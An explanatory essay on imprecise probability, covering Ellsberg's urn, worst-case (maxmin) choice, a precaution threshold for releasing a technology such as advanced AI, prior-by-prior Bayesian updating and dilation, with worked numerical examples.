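# Updating sets of priors, dilation, and whether evidence reduces ambiguity about AI risk

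## Sets of priors, worst-case choice and what it means to reduce ambiguity

In the standard theory of rational belief, a person who is unsure whether something is true has a degree of belief in it, a single number between 0 and 1. Many statisticians, economists and philosophers think that requiring a single number is often too demanding. They instead represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, and study how she should choose and learn when those distributions disagree. This approach is called imprecise probability or multiple priors, among other names. Engineers and economists use it, and it is relevant to arguments about advanced AI because there is little historical record from which to settle a probability of catastrophe.

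A few terms come from ordinary probability. A prior is the probability distribution that a person holds before some evidence arrives. A likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two, so that the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose an inspector assigns a prior probability of 10% to a bolt being cracked, and her gauge flags 80% of cracked bolts and 10% of sound ones. If the gauge flags this bolt, her probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. A colleague who starts from 20% and sees the same reading ends at 67%, and neither has made a mistake. If nothing in the workshop's records supports 10% over 20%, the inspector may prefer to keep every prior from 10% to 20%.

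She then has a set of priors, which are all the probability distributions she treats as admissible before the evidence arrives. An event's lower probability is the smallest that any member of the set gives it, and its upper probability is the largest, here 10% and 20%. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right, and the gap between the upper and lower probability measures it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which every member has a complete set of opinions. The comparison is useful because the upper and lower probabilities leave out a good deal, such as how a member's view on one question relates to her view on another. Members may also disagree about the gauge. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, distinguish doubt about what weights to put on rival models from doubt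 about whether the models themselves predict the data correctly.

Writers on AI risk give reasons to think that stating the risk as a single number would be falsely precise. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), scarce data is a familiar problem, and a deeper one is that nobody can conceive of all the relevant events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) is somewhat more hopeful. It attributes most of the uncertainty to incomplete knowledge of AI systems. It expects this uncertainty to last under current development methods, but says that building scenarios carefully can help reduce it. Whether "reduce" is the right word, and whether a reduction would justify less caution, depends on how sets of priors work.

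### Ellsberg's urn

The classic case against the single prior is a thought experiment from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. The reader chooses first between a bet on red and a bet on black, then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

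| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer to bet on red over black, and on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". In both choices they take the bet whose odds they know, which are one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow". No single prior is consistent with both preferences. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the colors. Preferring red to black requires r > b, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. The contradiction holds whatever the size of the prize.

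We can describe the urn with a set of priors that all give red a probability of 1/3. Black can have any probability b from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest, 2/3 − b. Black and yellow therefore each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, but "black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3 because the ambiguity about the two colors cancels when a bet covers both.

Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, review experiments with students, business owners, actuaries and executives, which mostly confirm that people choose as Ellsberg guessed. In one series, MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of red balls between 20% and 50%, and the pattern was most common at 33%. But the aversion to unknown odds shrinks considerably when people price each bet on its own instead of comparing two side by side, and some people prefer the unknown odds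 when the known chance of winning is small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites newer experiments in which the pattern is rarer than its fame suggests. These experiments don't settle whether the choices are reasonable. Ellsberg thought they could be, and he made them himself and stood by them after reflection.

### Choosing by the worst case

A set of priors does not yet say what to choose. The best-known rule for that is maxmin expected utility, to which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave an axiomatic foundation. Let C be the set of priors, u the utility of each outcome, and f an option that leads to outcome f(s) in state s. The value of the option is its lowest expected utility over the set:

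V(f) = min { Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) : p in C }.

The decision maker picks the option with the highest V. Suppose $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0. The bet on "red or yellow" then has an expected utility of r + y, which is smallest under the prior on which all 60 unknown balls are black, so the bet is worth 1/3. By the same method, red is worth 1/3, black 0, and "black or yellow" 2/3, which gives Ellsberg's pattern in both choices. The set need not be this wide. Machina and Siniscalchi note that the pattern follows from any set in which the probability of red stays at 1/3 and the probability of black runs from somewhat below 1/3 to somewhat above it.

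The decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected early on that someone with these preferences should prefer a coin flip between her two favorite bets to a coin flip between the two she turned down. Yet both coin flips give an even chance of $100 whatever the color of the ball, so she has no reason to prefer either.

The premise fails under maxmin. A bet on black and a bet on "red or yellow" hedge each other, since one pays exactly when the other does not, so a coin flip between them removes the ambiguity that made each unattractive. To allow for such hedging, Gilboa and Schmeidler assume that mixing two equally good options never makes a person worse off, and that mixing both sides of a comparison with the same sure thing never reverses it. These axioms and standard conditions such as transitivity all hold exactly when some set of priors and some utility function reproduce the person's choices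 by the formula above. Raiffa would reply that preferences should be independent of such mixing, so the two sides disagree about which axiom a rational person must satisfy.

Ellsberg wanted the worst case to be only one factor in a choice. His rule takes a weighted average of an option's expected utility on the best estimate and its lowest expected utility over the reasonable distributions, with more weight on the best estimate when the person is more confident in it. Other theorists average the worst case with the best case. Maxmin, which uses only the worst case, is the strictest of these rules and the simplest to apply to a decision about precaution.

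### The precaution threshold

Suppose someone must decide whether to release a new technology. If it is safe, release brings a gain B. If it is dangerous, release brings a loss L. Holding back brings 0 either way. With a probability p of danger, release has an expected utility of

(1 − p)B − pL = B − p(B + L).

This falls as p rises, so the worst prior in the set is the one with the highest probability of danger. Call that upper probability q. The worst-case value of release is B − q(B + L), and a maxmin decision maker holds back whenever it is below 0, that is, whenever

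q > B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the precaution threshold. With B = 1 and L = 17/3, a loss nearly six times the gain, the threshold is 1 / (20/3) = 0.15. If the set of priors puts the probability of danger anywhere from 5% to 30%, the worst-case value of release is 1 − 0.30 × 20/3 = −1, so the decision maker does not release. Someone with a single prior compares her one probability with the same threshold, so at 10% she would release.

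This result depends heavily on setting the value of holding back to 0, which assumes that holding back has no ambiguity of its own. Ellsberg saw that worst-case rules favor the status quo for this reason, and that a familiar course sometimes seems unambiguous because people have overlooked its dangers. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) gives the example that slowing AI research might help prevent human extinction or might delay large improvements in millions of lives. If the worst-case loss from waiting is c, the threshold rises to (B + c) / (B + L). In the example above, a loss of 1/3 would raise it from 15% to 20%.

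Stewart also proves that some versions of the precautionary principle are incoherent. One of them ranks options only by their chance of catastrophe and permits either option when the chances are equal. This conflicts with the modest idea that making a better outcome more likely at the expense of a worse one is an improvement, because such a change can leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged. The threshold is a different kind of rule because it weighs the gain against the loss, and a large enough B will outweigh any upper probability below 1.

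### Moving, narrowing and lowering the range

Evidence can move the whole range of probabilities, narrow it, or lower its upper end. People often don't distinguish between these when they speak of "reducing uncertainty", but a maxmin decision maker responds to them very differently. The numbers below are based on the same gain and loss, so the threshold is the same 15%.

| Effect of the evidence | Range before | Range after | Worst-case value of release afterward | Choice |
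|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the range up | 5% to 30% | 10% to 35% | −1.33 | Hold back |
| Narrows it from below | 5% to 30% | 25% to 30% | −1.00 | Hold back |
| Lowers the upper end | 5% to 30% | 5% to 12% | 0.20 | Release |
| Lowers the upper end and widens the range | 16% to 20% | 1% to 14% | 0.07 | Release |

In the second row, ambiguity falls from a gap of 25 points to one of 5, but the worst-case value of release does not change. In the last row, the gap more than triples, yet the decision maker now chooses release. Reducing ambiguity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for relaxing precaution. Moving the range down helps only because it lowers the upper end, and it changes the choice only if the upper end reaches the threshold. A fall in the upper end from 30% to 20% improves the worst case but does not change the choice.

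This gives some support to the demand in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) that safety research should bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes, not just report average performance. A study that improves the average estimate but does not change the most pessimistic admissible prior gives a maxmin decision maker no reason to act differently.

The lower end of the range helps show whether every prior supports the choice, though it does not affect the choice itself. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates two standards that can be applied to the same set of priors: an option may be at least as good as another under every prior, or it may only have the better worst case. Since holding back is worth 0 under every prior, release meets both standards at the same point, when the upper probability is 15% or lower. Holding back meets the stricter standard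 only when the lower probability is at least 15%. With a range of 5% to 30%, release is better under some priors and worse under others, and the decision maker holds back because of her attitude to ambiguity. With a range of 25% to 30%, holding back is better under every prior, so anyone who picked a single prior from the set would also hold back. Narrowing the range does not change the decision in this case, but it removes a reason to disagree about it.

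A narrow range of probabilities also doesn't prove that there is much evidence. John Maynard Keynes observed in 1921 that new evidence can raise or lower a probability but always adds to the "weight" behind it. The gap between upper and lower probability doesn't reliably measure that weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom reports that a coin favors heads and the other that it favors tails. Their reports add evidence, but a reasonable range might well be wider after hearing them.

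Other decision rules weaken these results. Under Ellsberg's weighted rule, the decision maker compares the threshold with a weighted average of her best estimate and the upper probability, and the weight on the estimate reflects her confidence in it. If her best estimate is 8% and the upper probability is 30%, raising the weight on the estimate from 1/4 to 3/4 lowers the average from 24.5% to 13.5%. Evidence that only made her more confident in her estimate would then be enough for release, even though the range was as wide as before. Anyone who says that safety research has justified less caution should therefore say whether the range or the confidence has changed.

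A given kind of evidence may be unable to reduce some ambiguity. If an assistant draws from Ellsberg's urn and reports only "red" or "not red", even a million reports will give no information about the split between black and yellow. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) treats the general case, in which Bayesian updating revises the part of the set of priors that bears on what people can observe and leaves the rest unchanged.

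How far the upper end falls also depends on how the decision maker revises her set of priors, and theorists divide into roughly four camps on how she should do this. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, describes revision as two steps, first discarding priors that the evidence has made implausible and then applying Bayes' rule to the rest. Full Bayesian updating skips the first step and updates every prior, which sometimes leads to dilation, where every possible result of an observation widens the range. Maximum likelihood updating discards all priors except those that gave the observed event the highest probability. A third camp starts from dynamic consistency, the requirement that a plan judged best before the evidence is still judged best after it, and asks the decision maker to keep to her original plan. The fourth rejects sets of priors and asks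 her to choose a single prior, however rough, and revise that.

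## Updating every prior

Full Bayesian updating, which revises every prior and discards none, is also called prior-by-prior updating or, among statisticians, the generalized Bayes rule. If C is the set of priors and E is the event that the decision maker learns, her new set is

C given E = { p(· | E) : p in C }.

After updating on evidence E, the lower probability of an event A is the smallest value of p(A and E) / p(E) over the priors p in the set, and the upper probability is the largest. This ratio is defined only when p(E) is above 0, so the rule applies directly when every prior gives E a positive probability.

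The inspector's range of 10% to 20% becomes 47% to 67% if the gauge flags the bolt, and 2.4% to 5.3% if it doesn't. A flag doubles the width of her range and no flag cuts it by more than two thirds, although she updates every prior the same way.

### The urn

Suppose an assistant draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and reports only that it is not yellow. With b again for the probability of black, Bayes' rule gives

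P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b) = 1 / (1 + 3b).

| Black balls | Yellow balls | Probability of "not yellow" | Probability of red afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The probability of red was exactly 1/3 before the report and now ranges from 1/3 to 1, as Cheng also calculates. If the urn has no yellow balls, the report was certain in advance and leaves the probability at 1/3. If it has 60, the report rules out every ball that isn't red and raises the probability to 1. The decision maker doesn't know how many yellow balls there are, so she doesn't know how much she has learned about red.

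The urn is not a case of dilation, because the range widens only under this result. If the assistant had reported "yellow", red would have a probability of 0 under every prior that allows for yellow balls, and the question would be settled. (The prior with no yellow balls gives that report a probability of 0, so Bayes' rule cannot update that prior, and it is dropped.)

The wider range affects choices. Before the report, a maxmin decision maker preferred the bet on "black or yellow" to the bet on "red or yellow". After the report, the first bet pays only on black and is worth 0, while the second is still worth 1/3. Her preference therefore reverses, which violates dynamic consistency.

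### Pires's axiom

What must a person's choices look like if she updates every prior? Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, answered this for someone who follows maxmin expected utility both before and after she learns E. Pires assumed that the person's tastes stay the same, and that once she knows E has happened she ignores what an option would have paid otherwise. One further axiom connects the two stages. Let f be an option with uncertain payoffs and x a sure payoff, and let fEx be the option that pays whatever f pays if E happens and pays x if it doesn't. With ~ for indifference, the axiom is

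if f ~ x once E is known, then fEx ~ x beforehand.

In words, if an option is worth x once the event is known to have happened, then changing it to pay x when the event doesn't happen makes it worth x beforehand. In the urn example, a bet on red is worth 1/3 after the report "not yellow", so a bet that pays 1 on red, 0 on black and 1/3 on yellow should be worth 1/3 before the report. Its expected utility is 1/3 + (1/3)(2/3 − b), which has a minimum of 1/3, at b = 2/3.

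To see why the axiom singles out full Bayesian updating, take any prior p and let m be the expected utility of f after p has been revised on E. Under p, the combined option is worth

p(E) · m + (1 − p(E)) · x,

which is a weighted average of m and x. A decision maker who updates every prior sets x equal to the smallest m in the set. No prior then puts the average below x, and the prior with the smallest m puts it exactly at x, so the worst case is x and the axiom holds.

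Now suppose she discards some priors when she learns E. For some option, a discarded prior will have an m below x. That prior was in her set before she learned E, so the combined option was worth less than x and the axiom fails. For example, maximum likelihood updating keeps only the prior with 60 black balls after the report "not yellow", which makes a bet on black worth 2/3. But the combined option, which pays 1 on black, 0 on red and 2/3 on yellow, was worth only 4/9 before the report. The axiom also fails if she adds beliefs that come from none of her priors, because for some option x is then below every m and the combined option is worth more than x. Pires proves that when every prior gives E a positive probability, the axiom holds exactly when full Bayesian updating produces the new set.

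The axiom is much weaker than dynamic consistency, which would make the same demand whatever the two options being compared pay when E fails. If that payoff is something other than x, uncertainty about E itself affects the worst case, and the worst prior for the whole option may differ from the worst prior for f once E is known. Pires's result shows what a person gives up by discarding priors, but it doesn't show that she is wrong to discard them. She can say that f is worth more after E because E has discredited the priors that made f look bad. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach 2021) builds a family of rules on a weaker axiom that allows for this.

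Another argument for updating every prior is that it preserves agreement among the priors. Suppose two options differ only if E happens. Under any prior, the difference in their expected utilities beforehand is p(E) times the difference afterward, so each prior favors the same option before and after. All the priors therefore favor an option after full Bayesian updating exactly when they all favored it before. *Revealed ambiguity and its consequences* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2008) shows that a form of dynamic consistency characterizes Bayesian updating of ambiguous beliefs, and *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (Faro and Lefort, 2019) uses the unanimous ranking alongside the maxmin one to justify updating every prior. In the urn example, only the worst-case ranking reverses. Priors with more than 30 black balls favor "black or yellow" both before and after the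 report, and priors with fewer favor "red or yellow" both times.

### Keeping views that the evidence has not refuted

Pires's own reason for preferring the rule is less formal. Someone who chooses by the worst case is likely to be "conservative" about her beliefs too, and to reject a prior only if she is sure that it could not be the true one. A single observation is rarely enough to make her sure. For example, the prior with 60 yellow balls gave "not yellow" a probability of 1/3, so learning that the ball is not yellow does not rule that prior out.

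The argument for updating every prior is strongest when the set represents incomplete knowledge of one correct distribution. If the correct prior is in the set at the start, full Bayesian updating guarantees that the correct posterior is in the set afterward. A rule that discards priors for predicting badly can discard the correct one, because even the correct prior will sometimes assign a low probability to what happens. This guarantee matters for decisions about precaution because the prior that sets the upper probability of danger may be the correct one. The guarantee does not apply if the original set omitted the correct prior, so it is less useful when that set was chosen carelessly.

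### Walley's coherence argument

The statistician Peter Walley defended the same rule by treating probabilities as betting prices. In his theory, as Miranda summarizes it in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, the lower probability of A is the highest price a person will pay for a ticket that pays 1 if A happens. The upper probability is the lowest price at which she will sell one. Between the two prices she may decline to trade. No combination of bets she accepts may guarantee her a loss. Coherence also requires that the bets she already accepts not commit her to a higher buying price than the one she has named.

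A conditional probability is a price for a bet that is called off if the conditioning event doesn't happen. Miranda gives the example of a three-horse race, with a set of priors that give the first horse a 10% to 30% chance of winning, the second 25% to 40% and the third 30% to 60%. Consider a ticket on the first horse that the bookmaker refunds if the third wins. At a price of 0.20, the buyer gains 0.80 if the first horse wins, loses 0.20 if the second wins, and breaks even if the third wins. Her lowest expected gain is 0.80 × 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.40 = 0, so 0.20 is the most she can pay without expecting a loss under any prior. Full Bayesian updating gives the same figure. Given that the third horse loses, the lower probability that the first wins is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40) = 0.20.

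This match holds in general. Under a prior p, a called-off bet on f at price x has expected gain p(E) · (m − x), where m is again the revised expected utility. The smallest gain across the set of priors is 0 exactly when x is the smallest m. This is Pires's condition in another form, as she points out. Coherence therefore fixes the called-off prices uniquely whenever the lower probability of E is above 0.

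Walley needs his updating principle to get from called-off bets to beliefs after the evidence. The principle requires a person to accept a bet after learning E if and only if she would accept it now on condition that it is called off if E is false. Much of the disagreement over the rule is about this principle. A critic can grant that present prices must be coherent but deny that future prices must match them, arguing that learning E may teach a person something about her priors.

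Some rules that don't update every prior run into sure loss. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) shows this with a puzzle about three prisoners, one of whom will be chosen at random for parole while the other two are executed. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. If A is the one to be paroled, the guard may name either B or C, and nobody knows how he would choose. Under Dempster's rule, a close relative of maximum likelihood updating, A's probability of parole rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. Both increases could be correct only if the guard were certain to name B when A is paroled and also certain to name C.

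This exposes a gambler who follows Dempster's rule to a sure loss. Before the guard speaks, she will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is executed, since she gives his execution a probability of 2/3. After the guard speaks, she will pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is spared. She has spent 1.05 and exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 0.05 whatever happens to A. Full Bayesian updating instead gives the probability that A is spared a range from 0 to 1/2 after either answer, which is dilation but does not lead to a sure loss.

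Full Bayesian updating can never produce sure loss. Under a single prior, the probabilities after each possible result average back to the original probability, so they can't all be higher or all be lower than it. Applying this to the priors at the two ends of the range shows that at least one result leaves the lower probability no higher than it was, and at least one leaves the upper probability no lower, a theorem stated in lecture notes from North Carolina State University (2022). *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics* (Martin 2022) explains that if a person would pay more for a bet after every possible result, her original price was too low. So nobody who updates this way can know in advance that a study will lower her upper probability of catastrophe, because she should then have lowered it already.

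### The objection that the rule never judges the priors

Full Bayesian updating never uses the evidence to decide which priors to keep. Kovach illustrates the problem with an investor, Kate, who asks three experts whether the economy will grow, hold steady or shrink. She then learns that unemployment has risen, which in the example rules out growth.

| Expert | Grow | Hold steady | Shrink | Probability of the news | Shrink, after the news |
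|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7/12 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/5 |
| Second | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| Third | 1/12 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 11/12 | 7/11 |

The first expert did much worse than the other two at predicting the news, but Kate still gives his view the same standing. Dropping him would leave her range for a shrinking economy at 1/5 to 7/11, because the second expert also ends at 1/5. The objection to keeping poorly predicting priors has more force in the urn example, where the prior that gave "not yellow" its lowest probability also puts the upper probability of red at 1. Pires concedes that the rule can seem extreme for this reason.

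Defenders of updating every prior reply that evidence still counts, because it changes the probabilities inside each prior. *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating* (Heyen, 2017) describes an urn with one black ball, one white ball and a third that is black or white. Suppose the priors give the third ball a 25% to 75% chance of being black. Each time someone draws a black ball and puts it back, the odds that the third ball is black double. Once black draws outnumber white by ten, the range is 99.7% to 99.97%, and the decision maker has not discarded any priors.

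The reply fails if the set includes a prior that is certain of the answer. If the priors range from 0% to 100%, no number of draws moves either end of the range. Gong and Meng find the same failure for full Bayesian updating whenever it starts without prior information. Heyen's remedy is to leave such priors out of the initial set. That is sensible where nobody has grounds for certainty, but it makes the rule depend on a judgment about the priors made before any evidence comes in.

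Heyen also argues that discarding priors can make the more cautious of two people the less cautious one after both see the same evidence. He compares a very cautious person, whose probability that the third ball is black ranges from 0% to 100%, with a less cautious one, whose range is 25% to 75%. Both see one black draw, and both drop every prior that gave it less than four fifths of the highest probability in their set. The bottom of the very cautious person's range jumps from 0 to 3/4, while the other's rises from 1/4 to 4/7. This happens because the wider set contained extreme priors that predicted the draw best. Full Bayesian updating prevents this reversal, since a set that contains another before the evidence still contains it afterward, but it also means that the very cautious person learns nothing from the draw.

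Another argument for updating every prior is that the result doesn't depend on the order of the evidence. In another of Kovach's examples there are four possible states, and the evidence eventually rules out the last two. A person who uses maximum likelihood updating gives the first state a probability of 1/2 if she learns this all at once, but 2/3 if she learns first that the fourth state is ruled out and then that the third is. This happens because, after the first step, she discards priors that the complete evidence would have favored. Full Bayesian updating gives a range of 1/2 to 2/3 either way, and Kovach shows that it is the only rule in his family guaranteed to be independent of order.

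Full Bayesian updating is the most demanding of these rules for releasing a technology, because a release that passes the precaution threshold under it also passes under the others. Any rule that discards priors before applying Bayes' rule ends with a subset of the same posteriors, so its upper probability of danger can be lower but never higher.

A test result can still bring the whole range below the threshold. Take the earlier range of 5% to 30% and the threshold of 15%, and suppose that under every prior, a test clears 90% of safe technologies and 30% of dangerous ones. A pass lowers the range to between 1.7% and 12.5%, so the decision maker releases the technology. Here the priors differ on the probability of danger but not on how likely a safe or dangerous technology is to pass. In the urn example, every prior gave red the same probability, but the probability of the report "not yellow"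 if the ball wasn't red ranged from 0 to 1.

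## How new evidence can widen the range of probabilities

In the urn example, only one of the assistant's two possible reports widened the range for red. When priors disagree about what the evidence means, the range can widen whatever the evidence turns out to be, and this is dilation. For an exact definition, let L(A) and U(A) be the lower and upper probability of an event A. Suppose an observation has several possible results, exactly one of which will occur, and every prior gives each of them a positive probability. The observation dilates A if, for every possible result B,

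L(A | B) < L(A) ≤ U(A) < U(A | B).

The new range must therefore extend past the old one at both ends. A range that grows wider but also shifts, so that one of the old ends falls outside it, does not count. (Some papers call this strict dilation and use the shorter name even if only one end moves.)

Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld noticed dilation while responding to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 argument that free information is always worth having. Seidenfeld and Wasserman made the first systematic study of it in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993).

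### Two tosses of a coin

The standard example is Walley's, and Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* works through a version of it. Someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss is fair on its own, but the second may depend on the first, and nobody knows in which direction or how strongly. Let m be the probability that both tosses land heads. Each toss lands heads with probability 1/2, so heads followed by tails has probability 1/2 − m, as does tails followed by heads. Two tails then has probability m. Nothing else restricts m, so the set has one prior for each value of m from 0 to 1/2.

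By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads on the second toss is m / (1/2) = 2m if the first lands heads, and (1/2 − m) / (1/2) = 1 − 2m if the first lands tails.

| Value of m | Second toss lands heads, before the first toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Every prior assigns probability 1/2 to heads on the second toss, but after either result of the first toss, the probabilities range from 0 to 1. Before the first toss, a maxmin decision maker would pay up to 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads. After seeing the first toss, she would pay nothing for that ticket or for one on tails.

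This could not happen to someone with a single prior. If m is 1/2, the second toss always matches the first, and if m is 0, it never does. A person sure of either value would know the second outcome as soon as she saw the first. The range widens because the same first result raises the probability of heads on the second toss to 1 under one prior and lowers it to 0 under the other.

In a comment published with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), the statistician Constantinos Goutis concluded that dilation reveals uncertainty rather than creating it. The person never knew how the two tosses were related, but the probability of the second toss alone didn't show this. Theorists still dispute whether that makes dilation rational.

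Seidenfeld and Wasserman illustrate the problem with a medical test. A physician tells a patient that he has a probability of 1/2 of having a fatal disease, and that she will test his blood tomorrow. Whatever the result, her probability that he has the disease will then range from 0 to 1. Should he agree to the test, or even pay to avoid it? The mathematics is the same as for the coin, with the blood test as the first toss and the disease as the second. An established test would not widen the range this way, because doctors know which result points to the disease.

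### What dilation requires

Under a prior p, a result B counts for A if p(A | B) is above p(A), and against A if it is below. If the two are equal, A and B are independent. Dilation can occur only if, for every possible result, the set contains at least one prior under which the result counts for A and at least one under which it counts against A.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman's Theorem 2.1 applies to convex sets of priors, which contain every weighted average of their members. If an observation dilates A, then for each possible result B, the set must also contain a prior under which A and B are independent.

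The proof is short. Since L(A | B) is below L(A), some prior p has p(A | B) below L(A), and therefore below p(A). Under p, then, B counts against A. The same reasoning at the upper end gives a prior q under which B counts for A. Now mix the two:

r = (1 − t)p + tq, with t running from 0 to 1.

The quantity r(A and B) − r(A) · r(B) is negative at t = 0 and positive at t = 1. It changes continuously, so it is 0 at some t in between, where A and B are independent. The mixture at that t belongs to the set because the set is convex. For the two tosses, mixing m = 0 and m = 1/2 in equal parts gives m = 1/4, which makes the tosses independent. The theorem needs convexity because a set with only the two extreme priors would still dilate but would have no independent member.

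As Pedersen and Wheeler emphasize, an observation can't dilate an event's probability if the two are independent under every prior. It also can't do so if even one of its possible results raises that probability under every prior, or lowers it under every prior. The test that clears 90% of safe technologies and 30% of dangerous ones therefore can't dilate the probability of danger, because a pass lowers that probability under every prior and so lowers the top of the range.

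Theorem 2.3 gives a sufficient condition for dilation. For every possible result B, the set must include a prior that gives A its lower probability, L(A), and under which B lowers the probability of A. It must also include a prior that gives A its upper probability and under which B raises it. The first prior makes L(A | B) lower than L(A), and the second raises the upper probability in the same way. The two tosses meet this condition because every prior gives heads on the second toss a probability of 1/2, which is therefore both the lower and the upper probability, and the set includes priors under which the tosses are positively correlated and priors under which they are negatively correlated.

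Many cases satisfy the first theorem's conclusion but not the second theorem's condition. Suppose half of all patients have a certain marker in their blood. One specialist thinks the marker is a sign of protection against a disease, and another thinks it is a sign of the disease. A doctor who trusts both equally adopts their two priors and every mixture of them.

| Link between marker and disease | Specialist | Before the test | Marker present | Marker absent |
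|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | First | 45% | 25% | 65% |
| Strong | Second | 55% | 75% | 35% |
| Weak | First | 45% | 41% | 49% |
| Weak | Second | 55% | 59% | 51% |

With the strong link, the doctor's range widens from 45%–55% to 25%–75% if the marker is present and to 35%–65% if it is absent, so the test dilates the probability of disease. With the weak link, the range widens to 41%–59% if the marker is present but narrows to 49%–51% if it is absent. The doctor's set contains an independent prior in both cases, so including one doesn't guarantee dilation. The strong link also produces dilation without meeting the condition of Theorem 2.3, because under the only prior that gives the disease a 45% probability, the marker's absence is evidence for the disease.

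In this example, the test causes dilation exactly when it moves each specialist's probability by more than the 10 points that separated them at the start. Wasserman and Seidenfeld derive a general version of this condition for sets built from two priors that link the events equally strongly but in opposite directions. Such a set dilates if uncertainty about how the two events are related is large enough compared with uncertainty about the event itself.

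They also find that agreement about the likelihoods reduces dilation but doesn't always remove it. Suppose a coin's probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. A person divides this scale into ten equal parts and gives each a probability of exactly 10%, but has no opinion about where in a part the true value lies. One toss then dilates only the two middle parts. The probability that the true value lies between 0.4 and 0.5 goes from 10% to a range of 7.4%–10.9% after heads, and to 9.3%–13.0% after tails. If she divides the scale more finely, the parts that dilate cover a smaller share of it.

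### Why the shape of the set matters

Statisticians often build a set of priors by starting from a best guess and allowing for some error. In a contaminated set, each prior gives most of the weight to the best guess, and the rest can go to any distribution. Suppose the best guess gets 90% of the weight, and under it A and B are independent and each have a probability of 1/2. The lower probability of A is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, when none of the other 10% falls on A, and the upper probability is 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, when all of it does.

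Now B occurs. The best guess contributes 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 to "A and B" and 0.45 to B as a whole. To make A as improbable as possible, put the free 10% on outcomes where B occurs and A doesn't. To make A as probable as possible, put it on outcomes where both occur. This gives

L(A | B) = 0.225 / 0.55 = 0.409 and U(A | B) = 0.325 / 0.55 = 0.591.

By symmetry, the range is the same if B does not occur. The free part was 10% of the total before the observation but can be 0.10 / 0.55, or 18%, of what remains. The wider range can change a decision. If A is the danger from a new technology and the precaution threshold is 57%, a maxmin decision maker would release the technology now but hold back after either result.

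The best guess here treats B as irrelevant to A, but a strong enough link between them would prevent the dilation. With these numbers, A's range dilates only if B changes the best guess for A by less than 5 points. If B raised the best guess from 50% to 60%, the range would become 49%–67% after B and 33%–51% otherwise. Both ranges are wider than the original 45%–55%, but neither contains all of it, so A's range would not have dilated.

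A density-ratio set allows for error differently, by limiting how much more probable one outcome can be than another. Suppose the outcomes are the four combinations of A or not A with B or not B, and the set contains every distribution in which no combination is more than 11/9 times as probable as any other. A is most probable when the two combinations with A have probability 11/40 each and the other two have 9/40 each, so its upper probability is 11/20, or 0.55. Its lower probability is 0.45, so the initial range is the same as for the contaminated set. If B occurs, the limit of 11/9 still applies to the two remaining combinations, so the range stays at 0.45–0.55.

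| Set of priors | Range for A before | Range after B, or after not B |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess 90%, anything 10% | 45%–55% | 40.9%–59.1% |
| Best guess 99%, anything 1% | 49.5%–50.5% | 49.0%–51.0% |
| Ratio of at most 11/9 | 45%–55% | 45%–55% |
| Ratio of at most 99 | 1%–99% | 1%–99% |

The small contaminated set in the second row dilates, but the very wide density-ratio set in the last row does not. This illustrates Wasserman and Seidenfeld's point that the shape of the set matters, not its size. In a density-ratio set around equally likely outcomes, the upper probability of an event depends only on the share of possible outcomes the event covers, so a result can raise the upper probability only by raising that share. The shares after the different results average back to the original share, so they can't all be higher. Seidenfeld and Wasserman prove that, among sets that treat all the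 outcomes of a uniform distribution symmetrically, density-ratio sets are the only ones that never dilate any event.

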